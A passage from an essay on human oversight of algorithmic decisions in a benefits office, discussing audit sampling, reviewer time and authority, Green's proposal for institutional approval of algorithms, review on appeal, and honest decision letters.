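Planted errors may not resemble real ones, so an office should also have experienced staff decide a random sample of approved cases again, without seeing the score or the caseworker's reasons. Suppose caseworkers approve 10,000 recommendations in a year, and the experienced staff disagree with 24 of the 300 they sample, or 8%. If the experienced staff are right, about 800 approvals were wrong, with a 95% interval from roughly 540 to 1,160.

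The office can calculate a detection rate from this by also checking the overrides. If caseworkers correctly overruled 150 recommendations in the same year, they caught 150 of about 950 errors, or 16%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar records for work that AI systems do inside companies, including what kind of human review each item had, what defects it contained, how serious they were and when somebody found them. A manager could then see whether longer reviews caught more defects.

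An audit costs more per case than planting errors because someone has to decide each file properly, and auditors make mistakes too. Two careful officials may disagree about whether a claimant made a reasonable effort to find work. The office could measure how often this happens by giving some files to two auditors. If the auditors disagree with each other in 6% of cases, an 8% disagreement with the caseworkers is little evidence of a problem.

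Looking for reviewers who never disagree with the model can't replace an audit, because even a perfect reviewer may see no errors to disagree with. Wagner's criterion about disagreement had the same problem. If a model is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer who handles 200 recommendations has a 13% chance of seeing no errors.

### Time and the power to overrule

Reviewers can't use judgement if they have no time to check anything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates this with an AI reviewer, which is easier to control than a person. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure, against company accounts. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. People get tired and distracted, so extra time would probably help them less.

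Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they find. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish a reviewer who can only let a process continue or stop it from one who makes the final choice, and from one who contributes at several points along the way. Their example is a route planner, which might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, several to choose from, or a series of questions about where and when to travel. A caseworker who can only approve or block a refusal is like the driver offered one route. If he could correct the claimant's record and rerun the model, he would have more influence and might discover that the address changes mattered.

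Chiodo and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the person must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and intend to do the job properly. An office can use a memo to grant the power to intervene, but the other conditions are harder to arrange. The original caseworker already has some time and the authority to pay any claim, so extra time would help more if he had to use it before seeing the score. Five more minutes on each of 10,000 claims a year would take about 830 hours, roughly half of one person's working time.

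### Green's case for institutional oversight

An office might try all this and find that its reviewers still catch only 15% of errors. Green argues that governments shouldn't then treat the reviewers as a safeguard. Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms well, and also objects that requiring them to do so legitimises flawed systems, because legislators and the public worry less once they hear that a person has the final say. Agencies that praised an algorithm when they bought it can then blame the reviewer when it fails.

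In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the software all blamed the investigators, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were probably careless, but they hadn't chosen to use such unreliable software.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual decision to the institution, in two stages:

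1. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency writes a report to justify it. The report must show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The evidence should include experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it.
2. The agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model is a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

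Agencies would also have to keep monitoring the system after they adopt it. Under this scheme, before buying the model, the benefits office would have had to disclose that frequent moves raise a claimant's score. Someone from a women's refuge could then have objected at a public meeting before the office refused anybody.

The obvious objection is that few people will attend, and Green accepts that robust public participation "remains an open challenge". A more serious worry is that the agency may choose the vendor first and then write the report to justify the choice, which would be rationalisation on a larger scale. Independent testing would help, but somebody has to pay for it and choose the testers.

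The scheme also requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. If officials make worse decisions than the model would, those decisions will harm people while the agency gathers evidence. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its procedures in other ways, which is true, but the scheme doesn't require the agency to do so. The claimant would also still need an accurate reason for her own refusal, and approving the model in advance can't provide one.

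### Human review only on appeal

Another option is to let the algorithm decide and bring in a person only when somebody appeals. *How AI Can Learn From the Law* argues for this by analogy with courts, using medical examples such as organ allocation and fertility care. Appeal reviewers see far fewer cases, so they can study each one. They can also consider hard-to-quantify facts that the algorithm never had.

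Whether this catches more errors than routine review depends on how many wrongly refused claimants appeal. If one in five appeals, and appeal reviewers correct 80% of those refusals, appeals correct 16% of all wrongful refusals. That is about the same share as caseworkers would correct if they read every file and caught 15%, and it takes much less work. If only one in twenty appeals, the share corrected through appeals drops to 4%.

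Green objects that people have to ask for help after the decision has harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Getting a remedy can also be slow, and a patient whom the algorithm passes over for a kidney can't get that kidney by winning an appeal later. Appeals would also miss nearly all the errors in claimants' favour, because people rarely challenge decisions that benefit them.

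An appeal officer who starts from the score may still look for grounds to support it, so the office should have her decide the claim before she sees the score. The claimant also needs an honest account of the first decision to know what to dispute.

### Telling people that a computer decided

An office could stop presenting the decision as the caseworker's. The letter might read, "A computer model decided to refuse your claim. No officer has checked whether you are eligible. You can ask for an officer to check." Writing this takes no extra time and requires no understanding of the model, and it would spare the claimant from building her appeal around two payslips.

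The honest letter may reduce people's approval of the office, because they tend to see automated decisions as less fair, and in research Green cites they also found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. But an office whose caseworkers don't examine the cases has no right to the approval that people give to real human review. If the letter leads to more appeals, the office will have to pay for them, and some of the extra appeals will come from people it wrongly refused.

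A better objection is that the label doesn't explain why the model refused the claim. Officials might also use the label to deny responsibility for the result, although they chose the model and can stop using it. The letter should therefore state that the office is responsible and give whatever the office knows about the model, including its error rate for people like the claimant.

The label is also hard to word when a person contributed only a little to the decision. "Reviewed by an officer" would be true of the original caseworker but would mislead almost everyone who read it. An office that had tested its officers with planted errors could be more exact: "An officer approved this recommendation. In tests, our officers caught about 15 in every 100 wrong recommendations."
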